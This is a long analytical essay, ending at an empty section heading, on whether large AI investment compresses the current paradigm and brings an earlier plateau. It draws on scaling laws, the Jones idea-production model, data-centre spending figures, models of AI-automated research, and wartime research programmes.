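# Does heavy investment make AI's current methods mature and plateau sooner?

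## What the claim says and what it depends on

Artificial intelligence research tends to concentrate on one basic method for long periods. Since 2012 that method has been deep learning, in which a large network of simple numerical units learns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Much of deep learning then adopted the transformer, a network design from 2017. Since 2022 the field has focused mainly on large language models, which are mostly transformers that learn to predict text. The largest technology companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, much of it on the chips and data centres these models need.

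One argument is that heavy investment makes a method plateau sooner. With more people, more chips and more experiments running in parallel, researchers find the available improvements faster, so the method stops yielding gains years earlier than it would have in a smaller and poorer field. If this is right, a forecaster should treat today's fast progress partly as a sign that the plateau will come early. Otherwise, extending the present trend is a more reasonable guess.

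### The three links

The argument is a chain, and it needs every link:

1. Money makes research within a paradigm faster. A paradigm is a shared basic method that a field builds on.
2. A paradigm holds a limited stock of improvements, so faster research uses the stock up sooner.
3. No successor arrives in time, so the field plateaus. A plateau is a lasting fall in the rate of progress.

Suppose a paradigm offers fifteen years of work at the pace of a modestly funded field. If new money triples that pace, researchers finish the work in five years. With this compression, progress plateaus sooner but at the same level. Anyone who expected the faster pace to continue for another ten years would overestimate progress.

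Each link can fail while the others hold. Investment may speed up research only slightly, because a team has to wait for a training run to finish before it can study the result, and often before it can choose the next experiment. If the new money makes research only 10% faster, fifteen years of work would take a little under fourteen. The stock may still run out with no successor ready, but the plateau would have come at about the same time without the new money, so investment would not be the reason for it.

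The stock of improvements might also not be fixed, since a model that writes code or sets practice problems for the next model can add to it while researchers draw on it. Or the stock might be limited but so large that tripling the pace would still leave decades of work. This part of the argument is hard to check directly because nobody can count improvements that haven't been found.

Finally, a field can exhaust a method as predicted with little slowdown in progress if a better method is ready. Faster exhaustion makes this harder, because the successor has to arrive within five years rather than fifteen. It isn't clear whether investment helps, since some of it funds the search for new methods but it also draws people towards the one that already works. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) points out that deep learning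 itself spent decades as a minority programme that earlier consensus had largely discarded. Its successor may also need a few researchers to keep working on it while it is out of favour.

If each link has a 70% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the whole argument has about a 34% chance of holding. The chance of a plateau could be higher, because one could also come about in other ways.

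### Which paradigm?

People use "paradigm" for at least three things of different scope. The broadest is deep learning. The next is the transformer language model, which is one kind of deep learning. The narrowest is a particular recipe for training such models, such as pretraining, which means training a model to predict large amounts of text before any further training. A recipe can stop producing gains while language models keep improving, and language models could stall while deep learning advances in some other form. "The paradigm has plateaued" is therefore neither true nor false until someone specifies which one they mean.

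In November 2026 the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project that convenes a panel of experts every five years, published its third report. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, reported its warning about scaling, the practice of building AI with ever more computing power ("compute") and data. The panel calls scaling a "paradigm". According to Smith (2026), in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*, the panel found that scaling is running into limits of data and compute, while the frontier is shifting to reasoning and to the compute a model uses to work out an answer.

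This can be read as a report of trouble with pretraining, but not with language models in general, because today's leading reasoning models are language models that have gone through further training. The panel also expects that, if the current pace holds, the next five years will surprise people as much as the last five did, so it does not seem to think the field is on a plateau.

Even the narrow reading is open to dispute. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) agree that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after pretraining, but they add that more pretraining compute still improves models.

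### S-curves and scaling laws

Predictions of a plateau usually assume that progress follows an S-curve, starting slowly, speeding up, then flattening as the technology nears its limits. The standard formula is P = K / (1 + e^(−r(x − m))), where P is performance, K is the ceiling, r sets the steepness and m marks the midpoint. The argument depends on what x, the quantity on the horizontal axis, measures. If x is accumulated research effort, money moves the field along the curve faster and brings the plateau sooner, as in the first two links of the argument. If x is the date, money makes no difference. A chart of performance by year can't settle which is right, because research effort has grown over the same years.

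The formula is also almost exactly exponential far below the ceiling, so an exponential fits the early data equally well whether the ceiling is high and distant or low and near. The early part of an S-curve therefore gives almost no information about where the top is.

*The next wave of AI won't be driven by LLMs*, by the entrepreneur and academic Vivek Wadhwa (October 2024), illustrates the risk. It claimed that large language models were nearing the top of their S-curve and might already have peaked. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that leading systems had reached gold-medal performance on International Mathematical Olympiad questions, and that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. These systems were largely language models, so Wadhwa's claim about large language models in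 general was at best premature. His supporting examples, the internet and the smartphone, were also weak. He mostly describes their adoption, which flattens when a product runs out of new users, but technical performance would have to flatten for some other reason.

Scaling laws give a more exact picture, with a different shape. They are formulas, fitted to experiments, that relate a model's loss (how badly it predicts text) to the resources used to train it. The simplest form is L = E + a × C^(−α), where L is the loss, C is training compute, E is a floor that more compute can't lower, and a and α are constants, with α small. The loss above the floor falls as a power of compute.

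If α is 0.05, for example, ten times the compute multiplies the removable part of the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which is a cut of 11%. Each further 11% cut takes another tenfold increase, so the second requires 100 times the original compute. Halving the removable loss takes 2^20, or roughly a million, times the original compute.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, once estimated how spending more on computing affects the pass rate of computer programs written by AI models. Raising the budget from $10 million to $100 million lifted the pass rate from about 65% to about 75%. The predicted rate was only about 80% for a billion dollars, and 90% for a trillion. These figures are old, and the best results had already exceeded them when CSET wrote, because users had found more inventive ways to apply existing models. A scaling law describes what happens when researchers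 add compute to one method and change nothing else, but in practice they change many other things too.

### When rising costs become a plateau

All of this shows diminishing returns, meaning that each further unit of effort buys less progress. It does not yet show a plateau. The relation between the two is easiest to see in a small identity:

progress per year = gain per doubling of effort × doublings of effort per year

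Suppose each doubling of effort adds 5 points to a test score, and effort doubles every six months. Progress is then 10 points a year. Each point takes more effort than the last, so returns diminish throughout, but the yearly rate stays the same. A field can continue this way for as long as effort keeps doubling every six months.

The rate can drop in two ways. The first is an input limit, where effort would double only every two years because money, chips, power, data or researchers can no longer grow as fast as before. Progress would fall to 2.5 points a year, even though each doubling would still add as many points as it used to. The second is idea exhaustion, where effort would still double every six months, but each doubling would add only 1.25 points because researchers have already found most of the improvements available within the paradigm. Progress would again fall to 2.5 points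 a year.

A plateau caused by limited inputs looks the same on a chart of test scores as one caused by exhausted ideas. Only a record of how much effort went in can distinguish them. If inputs were the limit, there are still improvements to find, and more funding or cheaper chips would restart progress. But if the ideas are exhausted, spending more money on the same method brings very little improvement.

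The compressed-paradigms argument is about running out of ideas, but people often support it with evidence of limits on inputs. For example, Constantin lists two constraints from the AI100 report: a shortage of new high-quality data and the excessive cost of compute for frontier models. These may well slow pretraining, but they don't show that ideas are running low.

### The present scale of the money

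Four American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft) spend far more than the rest on buildings and equipment, known as capital expenditure. The analyst Charles Fitzgerald adds up their accounts on his site Platformonomics. Their total rose from $155 billion in 2023 to $251 billion in 2024 (Platformonomics, *Follow the CAPEX*, 2025) and $416 billion in 2025 (Platformonomics, *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*). For 2026, the companies' guidance at the end of October totaled between $720 billion and $740 billion (Fitzgerald, *Follow the CAPEX*, 2026). Spending has not begun to level off. It grew 62% in 2024 and 66% in 2025, and will grow about 75% in 2026 if the guidance holds.

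There are signs of strain, however. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital spending, fell by 70% in a year to about $62 billion, on Fitzgerald's figures. Microsoft lowered its 2026 plan from $175 billion to $170 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Its finance chief told analysts that demand still exceeded supply, as Chittum (2026) reported in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*. Mint's *Big tech strikes gold with AI, but at a steep cost* described shortages of memory chips, fibre-optic cable, electric power and land. This is a small-scale example of an input limit, in which companies are willing to pay for capacity that they cannot yet get.

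The size of the largest computing sites is a physical measure of the same growth. The research group Epoch AI tracks these sites using satellite images and permits. In November 2026, its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first, at about 1,037 megawatts. San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Colossus 2, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, was second by power, at about 946 megawatts, but leads by computing capacity. The Russian outlet iXBT reported Epoch AI's estimate that Colossus 2 has the computing capacity of about 1.11 million Nvidia H100 chips (*Крупнейший в мире суперкомпьютер Colossus 2 Илона Маска уже опередил Stargate*, 2026). The largest site in August 2024 had the capacity of about 80,000. Epoch AI calculates that the record has doubled every seven months since then.

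Research output has shifted in the same direction, though less steeply. Lu and colleagues examined 7.2 million papers and found that AI's share of computer-science publications rose from 40% in 2017 to over 55% in 2025.

None of these figures measures research effort, which the first link depends on. Research effort consists of researchers, the compute they use to try out ideas, and any AI systems that do research work. Capital expenditure pays for that compute, but also for serving customers. Amazon's total includes nearly $40 billion in 2025 for its business outside cloud computing, such as warehouses and trucks, and Google's covers Search and YouTube. Capital spending nearly tripled between 2024 and 2026, but that doesn't show how much research effort grew over the same period.

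### Four positions

**Early exhaustion.** On this view, all three links hold, and concentrated effort is already exhausting the current paradigm. Lu and colleagues come closest to stating this outright. They write that "The cycle is compressing," meaning that successive cycles in modern AI saturate earlier and decline more sharply. They argue that attention crowds onto the winning method and depletes the variety that a successor would draw on, but they concede that the data since 2022 are too thin for a definitive claim.

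In the **faster succession** scenario, investment also funds the next paradigm, so methods reach their limits sooner and new ones replace them sooner, without a long plateau. The AI100 panel leans toward this view about training recipes. According to Constantin, the panel expects future gains to come more from better algorithms, smaller models, and longer reasoning. Wadhwa also expects a new S-curve, one level above training recipes, but he thinks most investors in the current one will lose their money before the new one arrives.

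In the **little compression** case, more money does not shorten some steps in research, such as long training runs, building a data centre, the years a newcomer takes to learn the field, and discoveries that depend on earlier ones. Ten times the money then speeds up research only modestly, and today's methods will last about as long as they would have with less spending.

**The end of spending growth.** In this version of the claim, rapidly growing inputs explain most of the recent progress, and they cannot keep growing at this rate. Some forecasters make the stronger claim that it is "this decade or bust". Bengio and colleagues think it plausible that bottlenecks in data or energy will cause a slowdown or plateau before 2030, but they also think it plausible that progress will continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. This kind of slowdown could happen while there were still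 many improvements to be found within the current paradigm.

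## Economic models of how far spending can compress research

How far money can compress research depends on how much faster discoveries come when more people and chips work on a problem, and on how quickly the remaining discoveries get harder. Economists have a standard equation with a term for each. Charles Jones proposed it in 1995 to describe productivity growth across a whole economy, and others have since applied it to single technologies such as computer chips, crops and medicines. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write this "Jones law of motion" as:

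(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ·A^(−β)·I^λ

- A is the level of the technology. In AI it usually stands for algorithmic efficiency, so A doubles when researchers learn to train an equally capable model with half the compute. The left-hand side is the growth rate of A.
- I is research effort at a given moment.
- λ (lambda) is the parallelisation exponent, which sets how strongly the pace of discovery responds to effort. If λ is 1, doubling effort doubles the pace. If it is 0.4, doubling effort raises the pace by 32%.
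- β (beta) is the difficulty exponent, which sets how quickly further improvements get harder. If β is 0.32, each doubling of A cuts the growth that a given effort produces by about 20%.
- θ (theta) is a constant for the general productivity of research.

### What finishing early costs

Collecting the A terms on one side gives A^(β−1) dA = θ·I^λ dt. Adding up both sides from year 0 to year T gives:

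A(T)^β = A(0)^β + β·θ × (the sum of I^λ from year 0 to year T)

Effort affects technology only through that sum, so two fields that start at the same level of technology and accumulate the same sum of I^λ end up at the same level, whether they take five years or fifteen.

This makes it possible to put a price on compression. A field that works at constant effort I for T years accumulates I^λ × T. To get there k times sooner, it has to accumulate the same amount in T/k years, so I^λ has to be k times as large. Yearly effort must therefore rise by a factor of k^(1/λ). The work lasts only 1/k as long, so total effort changes by a factor of k^(1/λ − 1). Halving the time costs:

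| λ | Yearly effort | Total effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2x | unchanged |
| 0.5 | 4x | 2x |
| 0.4 | about 5.7x | about 2.8x |

When λ is 1, a field can finish sooner with the same total effort. When λ is below 1, the total effort needed to finish sooner rises quickly. If λ were 0.4, the imaginary field that finished fifteen years of work in five would need almost sixteen times its original yearly effort.

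The value of 0.4 comes from Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI investment, automation and economic growth affect one another. Epoch AI took it, with some hesitation, from work by Erdil and colleagues on Stockfish, an open-source chess program with unusually good records. The value is too uncertain to rely on heavily, because Erdil and colleagues warn that adding data on research effort often fails to make the law fit any better than assuming that effort has no effect.

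The 0.4 exponent also applies to human labour rather than spending. Doubling the budget may not double the research, because rapid hiring raises wages. In GATE, a 10% rise in spending yields only about 3.5% more labour, which lowers the exponent for spending to 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14. (The model's parameter table lists 0.0625, which doesn't match that calculation.) With an exponent of 0.14, halving the time would take roughly 141 times the yearly spending.

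That is probably too pessimistic for AI, where much of the money buys chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that the price of compute falls rapidly while wages do not. Still, the choice of exponent matters a lot. If research effort had tripled between 2024 and 2026, roughly as capital spending did, discovery at a given level of difficulty would be 55% faster with an exponent of 0.4 but 17% faster with an exponent of 0.14.

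### When effort stops growing

So far effort has been constant. In practice it has grown, and the Jones law gives a simple account of what that growth does. Write g for the growth rate of A. Rising effort pushes g up and rising difficulty pulls it down. If effort grows at a steady rate, g settles where the two cancel:

g = (λ/β) × the growth rate of effort

The returns to research, r, are the ratio λ/β. GATE's values of λ = 0.4 and β = 0.32 give r = 1.25, in line with estimates for several kinds of software. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, its continuous growth rate is ln 3, or about 1.10. To sustain that, research effort has to grow at a continuous rate of 1.10/1.25 = 0.88, which means multiplying by about 2.4 each year.

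Now freeze effort. Nothing offsets the rising difficulty any more, and each 1% gain in A lowers the growth rate by β%. That gives dg/dt = −β·g², whose solution is:

g(t) = g₀ / (1 + β·g₀·t)

Here g₀ is the growth rate at the moment effort stops growing, and t is the number of years since. With g₀ = 1.10 and β = 0.32, the rate after five years is 1.10/2.76 = 0.40, so efficiency then improves about 1.5-fold a year instead of threefold. Over the five years it improves about 24-fold, compared with 243-fold if effort had kept growing.

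An input limit alone causes this plateau. The Jones law has no ceiling, so A keeps rising forever. A forecaster who believes the law as it stands should worry that spending will stop growing, but has no reason to expect ideas to run out.

The law still supports a weaker version of the early-plateau argument. With flat effort, the growth rate halves after 1/(β·g₀) years, which is under three years for a field improving threefold a year and nearly eight for one improving 1.5-fold a year. A heavily funded field therefore slows sooner once funding levels off, because its faster progress has been making further research harder more quickly. Even so, it is further ahead at every date than it would have been with less money.

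Flat spending could also hurt more than this formula implies, because a model's capability depends on the size of its training run as well as on algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if training compute grows along with them. In that case, if compute stopped growing, capability would eventually stop improving too. There is evidence that past algorithmic progress favoured large training runs, but this might be because researchers expected ever larger runs and designed for them. With a fixed amount of compute, they might look for methods that use it better.

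### A pool of ideas that can run out

The limited stock of improvements in the early-plateau argument needs a different model. The simplest assumes that a given effort uses up a constant fraction of whatever remains each year:

unused share = exp(−c·I^λ·t)

The constant c is larger when the pool is easier to use up. Progress is proportional to what is left in the pool, so once researchers have used 90% of it, the same effort produces progress at a tenth of the original pace. Spending more then uses up the last 10% faster but cannot add to the pool.

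GATE combines this idea with the Jones law. Its full version includes a maximum software efficiency, "based on the current paradigm of deep learning". As efficiency approaches this maximum, growth falls in proportion to the remaining logarithmic distance. With β set to zero and effort held constant, GATE's equation reduces to the formula above.

GATE's default maximum for efficiency is 10,000 times the early 2025 level, although the accompanying text gives 100,000, and the range runs from 50 to 100 million. If efficiency tripled every year, it would reach 50 times that level in under four years, 10,000 times in a little over eight, and 100 million times in about seventeen. Epoch AI calls this maximum highly speculative. One of its three rough arguments is that algorithms have improved about 10,000-fold since 2014 and could plausibly do so again.

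Another argument compares AI with the brain. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that language models learn very roughly 100,000 times less efficiently than people, and concludes that AI is far from its ceiling. I think this shows less about the current paradigm than it seems to, because the brain is evidence that some method can learn that efficiently, but not that deep learning can.

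The two models may also describe different things. Stockfish improved gradually for years, then jumped in 2020 when its developers introduced neural networks. An exponent fitted to that whole history combines refinements of one method with the introduction of another. A law without a ceiling could fairly describe a long series of paradigms even if each paradigm has a ceiling. If so, estimates of β from long histories may understate how quickly progress gets harder within a single paradigm.

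### Adding a successor

To see how a finite pool affects plateaus, suppose a modestly funded field would use 90% of its pool by year 25 and a successor would arrive in year 30 (the dates are invented). If funding were ten times higher from the start, then with λ = 0.4 research would go 10^0.4, or about 2.5, times as fast, and the field would reach 90% in year 10.

| Case | 90% of pool used | Successor arrives | Plateau |
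|---|---|---|---|
| Original effort | year 25 | year 30 | 5 years |
| Tenfold effort, search for successor speeds up equally | year 10 | year 12 | 2 years |
| Tenfold effort, successor's date unchanged | year 10 | year 30 | 20 years |

The plateau begins fifteen years earlier in both funded cases, but it is a short pause in one and lasts a generation of researchers in the other. The early-plateau argument therefore depends on whether money speeds up the search for successor methods, which we can't infer from the pool itself.

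The search for a successor can respond slightly less strongly to funding than ordinary research does without lengthening the plateau. In this example, tenfold funding lengthens the plateau only if the successor arrives after year 15, which corresponds to an exponent below about 0.3, compared with 0.4 for ordinary research.

Even in the third case, the well-funded field's longer plateau never puts it behind the poorer one. It gets the same improvements earlier and then waits. Money would harm progress only if it drew people away from the successor and delayed it, say to year 40. The well-funded field would then be behind from year 30 onwards.

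Models of AI research mostly leave this question open. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models a paradigm with a fixed limit. In this model, more spending moves the field towards the limit faster but doesn't change it, while a new architecture, training method or theoretical insight raises it. These breakthroughs come from outside the model, which has no equation linking them to spending. Adding one would require estimating how often spending produces a new paradigm, and there are few past cases to use.

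### Why ten times the effort does not give ten times the pace

The first reason for a λ below 1 is duplication, which economists call "stepping on toes". Ten laboratories working in secret will often try the same idea, and if one of them doesn't share a failed experiment, the other nine may each spend as much repeating it. Erdil and colleagues cite a review of many earlier studies that found fairly strong diminishing returns when more people work on research at once.

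Growing fields also tend to hire weaker researchers. The best people are usually already there, or join first, so the thousandth researcher adds less than the average of the first hundred. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) makes a stronger version of this objection. If research effort were a single quantity that could be added up, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led much of OpenAI's early work on language models. That seems wrong, so some discoveries may need a person of a certain ability, whom no number of less able people could replace.

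Some steps also have to happen in order, as when the result of one training run decides the next experiment. A power law such as I^λ overstates how much spending can shorten this kind of work, because it implies that enough effort can make any project arbitrarily short. If twelve training runs each take a month and each depends on the one before, they take a year on any budget, unless someone finds a way to learn the same thing from shorter runs.

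Burtsev's model has a limit of this kind. Suppose an improvement in AI helps researchers build a better successor, and this effect doubles with each development cycle. Six-month cycles then allow at most two doublings a year, however much research is done in parallel. Extra spending can bring a field close to that limit, but only a shorter cycle can raise it.

Researchers also need compute to run experiments, so if the supply of chips is fixed, adding researchers leaves each with fewer chips. How much this matters depends on whether they can compensate by choosing experiments more carefully or running smaller ones.

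A made-up formula illustrates how a shortage of compute could limit the gain from adding researchers. Let L be the number of researchers and E the amount of experiment compute, both relative to today, and let research effort be 2/(1/L + 1/E). With the same compute, ten times the researchers gives only 1.8 times today's effort, and even an unlimited number would only double it. Ten times as much of both gives ten times the effort. If researchers and compute could replace each other easily enough, there would be no such cap, but estimates of how easily they can do so have so far been inconclusive.

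This is one reason the large share of AI money spent on chips isn't obviously wasteful. It also means a chip shortage could slow research as well as the training of the final models.

### If AI does the research

The analysis so far treats research effort as something people pay for, but AI is becoming a source of research effort itself. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which better AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then builds better AI systems. If this loop is strong enough, progress could accelerate even without any increase in spending, and the calculation of what happens when effort stops growing would no longer apply.

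A loop of this kind can also be too weak to matter. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the photocopier as an example. The first successful plain-paper copier, in 1959, saved researchers time, including those at Xerox designing the next one. But each improvement sped up the next by far too little to cause runaway progress. In AI, a first generation of automated researchers might double the performance of the second, which might improve the third only 1.5-fold, and so on until the effect faded. MacAskill and Moorhouse think there is a roughly even chance that a software loop would instead drive accelerating progress. They also think any such loop must level off eventually.

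Cunningham and colleagues give an exact condition. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues without growth in human labour, compute or any other outside input. To measure capability they use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score for a model, combined from many benchmarks. Acceleration requires:

returns to research × rise in research effort per ECI point × ECI points gained from algorithmic efficiency > 1

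They set the first term to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year. They set the last to 6.5, which is roughly how many ECI points models have gained each time training compute rose by a factor of e (about 2.7), and they assume that better algorithms help as much as more compute does. The middle term therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one extra ECI point must make AI research and development (R&D) at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so by this test Anthropic's research would have needed to become 15% more productive when its staff switched to Opus 4.8.

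They estimate the actual figure at 9% per ECI point. In early 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineering. About 16 ECI points later, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9% a point ((ln 4)/16 = 0.087).

Several things suggest that even 9% is too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their gains. A fourfold gain on human tasks also means a smaller gain in total research effort, since research needs compute too. The comparison is also loose, because the survey was about Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points run up to Opus 4.8.

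A more serious problem is that the 9% may understate how strong the loop is now. It is an average over about a year and a half in which AI went from helping researchers little to helping them a great deal. If the first seven points had added nothing and the last nine had produced the whole fourfold gain, the recent figure would be 15% a point, right at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues say that the loop appears to be strengthening and that they can't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. This suggests that the loop was probably too weak to sustain itself on average over this period, but much less is known about how strong it is now.

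Even below the threshold, AI labour softens a slowdown. In the earlier example of flat effort, the loop in effect reduces β, because better algorithms now add some research effort. With the 9% estimate and GATE's returns to research of 1.25, efficiency would be improving about 2.1-fold a year after five years of flat human effort and compute, compared with 1.5-fold without the loop. GATE's value also lowers the threshold from 15% to about 12%, which is closer to the 9% estimate but still above it.

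Ramez Naam, a technology writer who is sceptical of a sudden takeoff, estimated in September 2026 that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. The figures of Cunningham and colleagues imply that it would need to be less than twice as strong. The difference between these estimates shows how poorly anyone outside the companies can measure the loop.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite conclusion about the loop's outcome in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In their simulation, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of work in other sectors produces a singularity, a point at which growth in the model becomes infinite, within six years. Their model has two reinforcing loops. Advances in one area of research help others, and a richer economy pays for more research. They find that the result holds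 despite bottlenecks if automation spreads quickly enough.

The two papers, which share Halperin as an author, don't flatly contradict each other. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether today's partly automated research already sustains itself, and their calibration leaves out the feedback loop through the economy. Davidson and colleagues assume that AI can already do all software research. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how soon, or whether, AI will reach that point.

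Automating most research tasks may speed up research far less than automating all of them. Benjamin Jones (2025), a different economist from the one behind the Jones law, finds that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks hold up the rest. If AI did nine-tenths of a project instantly and people then did the last tenth at their usual speed, with no overlap between the two, the project would go only ten times faster. Full automation removes that limit, so the simulation's results depend heavily on assuming it.

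AI research could also speed up for a while and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues consider a case in which AI is good at improving only one part of the training process. Progress speeds up until that part is no longer the bottleneck, then slows to the pace of the part AI can't improve. Some parts also have limited room for improvement. If the low-level code that runs calculations on the chips already runs at 50% of its possible efficiency, a million AI researchers could at most double that efficiency.

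AI labour doesn't prevent a paradigm from being exhausted either, if its pool of improvements is finite. In Burtsev's model, it brings exhaustion forward. Without feedback from AI to AI research, progress takes 24 years to get halfway to the paradigm's limit and 96 years to get four-fifths of the way. With the strongest feedback Burtsev tried, it gets halfway in 4.5 years and four-fifths of the way less than six months later, then slows sharply as the remaining improvements become harder to find. Burtsev chose these settings to show how the model behaves, not to make forecasts. But the results suggest that an intelligence explosion and an early plateau are compatible predictions. In a paradigm with a fixed limit, an intelligence explosion could be the quickest route to a plateau, unless the automated researchers also find the next paradigm.

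## Earlier surges of research funding

The Jones law implies that a field must keep increasing its research effort to maintain a steady pace of progress. Computer chips are the best-documented example. For about half a century, the number of transistors on a chip doubled roughly every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated how much research it took to sustain that pace.

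### Computer chips

They define research productivity as a ratio:

research productivity = growth rate of the technology ÷ effective number of researchers

For chips, the growth rate is 35% a year, the continuous rate equivalent to doubling every two years. To estimate the number of researchers, Bloom and colleagues added up R&D spending by 30 chipmakers and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment, then divided the total by the average income of university-educated men. The result is the number of skilled people the money could have hired. This measure counts R&D spending on equipment as well as staff, and it doesn't rise just because wages do.

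On this measure, research effort grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 while the pace of improvement stayed the same, so research productivity fell 18-fold, or 6.8% a year. The industry-wide multiple ranges from 8 to 26, depending on how broadly chip research is defined. For Intel alone it is 347, but Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so that figure mostly reflects the company's own growth.

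Chips improved no faster than they had in 1971 despite the extra money, but they would probably have improved more slowly without it. The Jones law gives a rough estimate of the difference. If doubling effort doubles the pace of discovery (λ = 1, the assumption Bloom and colleagues use), their figures imply a difficulty exponent β of about 0.19. With effort frozen at its 1971 level, chip density would have risen about 1,100-fold by 2014 instead of three-million-fold, and by then would have been doubling only about every eight years. The industry actually achieved an 1,100-fold gain in about 20 years. If λ was only 0.4, freezing effort would have mattered less, and density would still have been doubling about every four years in 2014.

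Investment therefore seems to have sped up the chip's development by decades without causing an early plateau. However, Bloom and colleagues assume constant growth of 35% rather than measuring it year by year. They base this on a long-run chart that is close to a straight line, but their calculation wouldn't show a mild slowdown towards the end.

They also suggest that research productivity in semiconductors may have fallen so quickly because effort rose so sharply, bringing the industry to the harder improvements sooner. This favours the early-plateau argument and seems to fit its first two links, but the industry kept up its pace because it could keep spending more. For crop yields, and for deaths from cancer and heart disease, they find that research productivity fell somewhat more slowly, by about 5% a year.

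The steady line may also combine the progress of several narrower paradigms. Chipmakers kept the silicon integrated circuit throughout, but they repeatedly changed transistor design and the way they printed circuits. Each of those methods could have reached its limits on schedule, with the next one ready in time.

New technologies haven't stopped American economic growth from needing more and more research. Bloom and colleagues studied the whole economy, where steam gave way to electricity and later to semiconductors. They found that since the 1930s, research effort has risen 23-fold while productivity growth has fallen by more than 40%, so research productivity is down 41-fold. This is evidence against a version of the idea that research gets harder within each method but a new method resets the difficulty.

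Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to measuring progress in doublings. Chips had become about 32 million times as dense as in 1970, so another doubling added 32 million times as many transistors to the same area as the first one had. It is not surprising that this took more researchers. Bloom and colleagues partly accept the objection, saying that a more accurate title might have asked whether *exponential growth* is getting harder to achieve. That is still the relevant question for AI, because forecasters usually extend exponential trends.

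### Crash programmes

The chip industry raised its research effort over four decades. Bloom and colleagues expect duplicated work and talent shortages to be worse when a field tries to double its research in a single year, which is closer to what AI companies are doing. Economists have studied such rushed research mainly in military projects.

In *Time-cost tradeoffs in uncertain empirical research projects*, Scherer (1966) considers a project with many possible approaches, each with a small chance of success. A manager can try them one at a time or several in parallel. Running them in parallel cuts the expected time, but under a variety of assumptions the expected cost rises at an increasing rate.

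Suppose, for example, that each approach takes a year, costs $1 million and has a 10% chance of working, regardless of how the others turn out. The manager tries a batch of approaches each year until at least one works.

| Approaches tried each year | Expected time | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | $10 million |
| 5 | 2.4 years | $12.2 million |
| 10 | 1.5 years | $15.4 million |
| 20 | 1.1 years | $22.8 million |

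Cutting the first few years from the project adds little to its cost. Trying five approaches at once instead of one at a time shortens the wait by three-quarters and costs only 22% more. Cutting the last few months is expensive, and no budget can bring the project below one year.

Trying many approaches at once only works if somebody can list ones that might succeed. If the solution depends on a principle nobody has thought of, none of the listed approaches can work, and trying twenty at once just spends the money twenty times as fast.

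American researchers in the Second World War achieved a great deal by working in parallel, but that work depended on earlier science. According to *Crisis Innovation* (Gross and Sampat, 2022), the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) began in June 1940 with eight people and grew into an agency of 1,500 with a budget in the billions. It paid for work on radar, atomic energy, malaria drugs and dozens of other projects.

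The agency often funded several approaches to the same problem at once to get results faster, as Gross and Sampat (2021) explain in *The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy*. Nobody knew which way of separating uranium isotopes would work on an industrial scale, so it funded several until one did. For penicillin, it backed some teams trying to synthesise the drug chemically and others trying to produce more of it from mould. The mould teams succeeded in producing large quantities during the war, but chemists didn't achieve a practical full synthesis until 1957, despite a large and urgent wartime effort.

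OSRD's leaders knew they were drawing on earlier discoveries. They thought the time for basic research was before a crisis, and James Conant, one of the agency's senior figures, wrote that "the basic knowledge at hand had to be turned to good account". Physicists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, before the agency existed. The Covid-19 vaccine programme, which the American government modelled on the Manhattan Project, also relied on years of earlier work on messenger RNA.

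Cutting the cost of training a language model is mostly engineering towards a known goal, so this kind of spending should help. Finding a replacement for the transformer, or for deep learning, is closer to a search for new principles. If money speeds up the engineering much more than the search, the field could be left with a long wait for a successor.

However, applied spending during the war also opened up new subjects. In *The Therapeutic Consequences of the War*, Gross and Sampat find that the medical part of the programme had mixed results during the war, but that the areas it supported grew rapidly afterwards. Growth was strongest in new subjects, where wartime support was still associated with about 60% more research decades later, compared with just under 20% more in established ones, according to NBER's *Long-Term Effects of the US Medical Research Effort During World War II*.

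Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, find that wartime contracts also helped create clusters of technology companies in the places that did the work, with effects that lasted until at least the 1970s. They attribute this largely to companies and skilled people gathering in the same places.

None of these fields seems to have run out of ideas early because of a crash programme. But the medical figures measure the amount of research, and researchers can publish more while learning less from each paper. The agency may also have picked subjects that were about to grow anyway. And the war interrupted research in other areas, so some of the growth it brought forward may have displaced discoveries elsewhere.

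### A budget that doubled and then stopped

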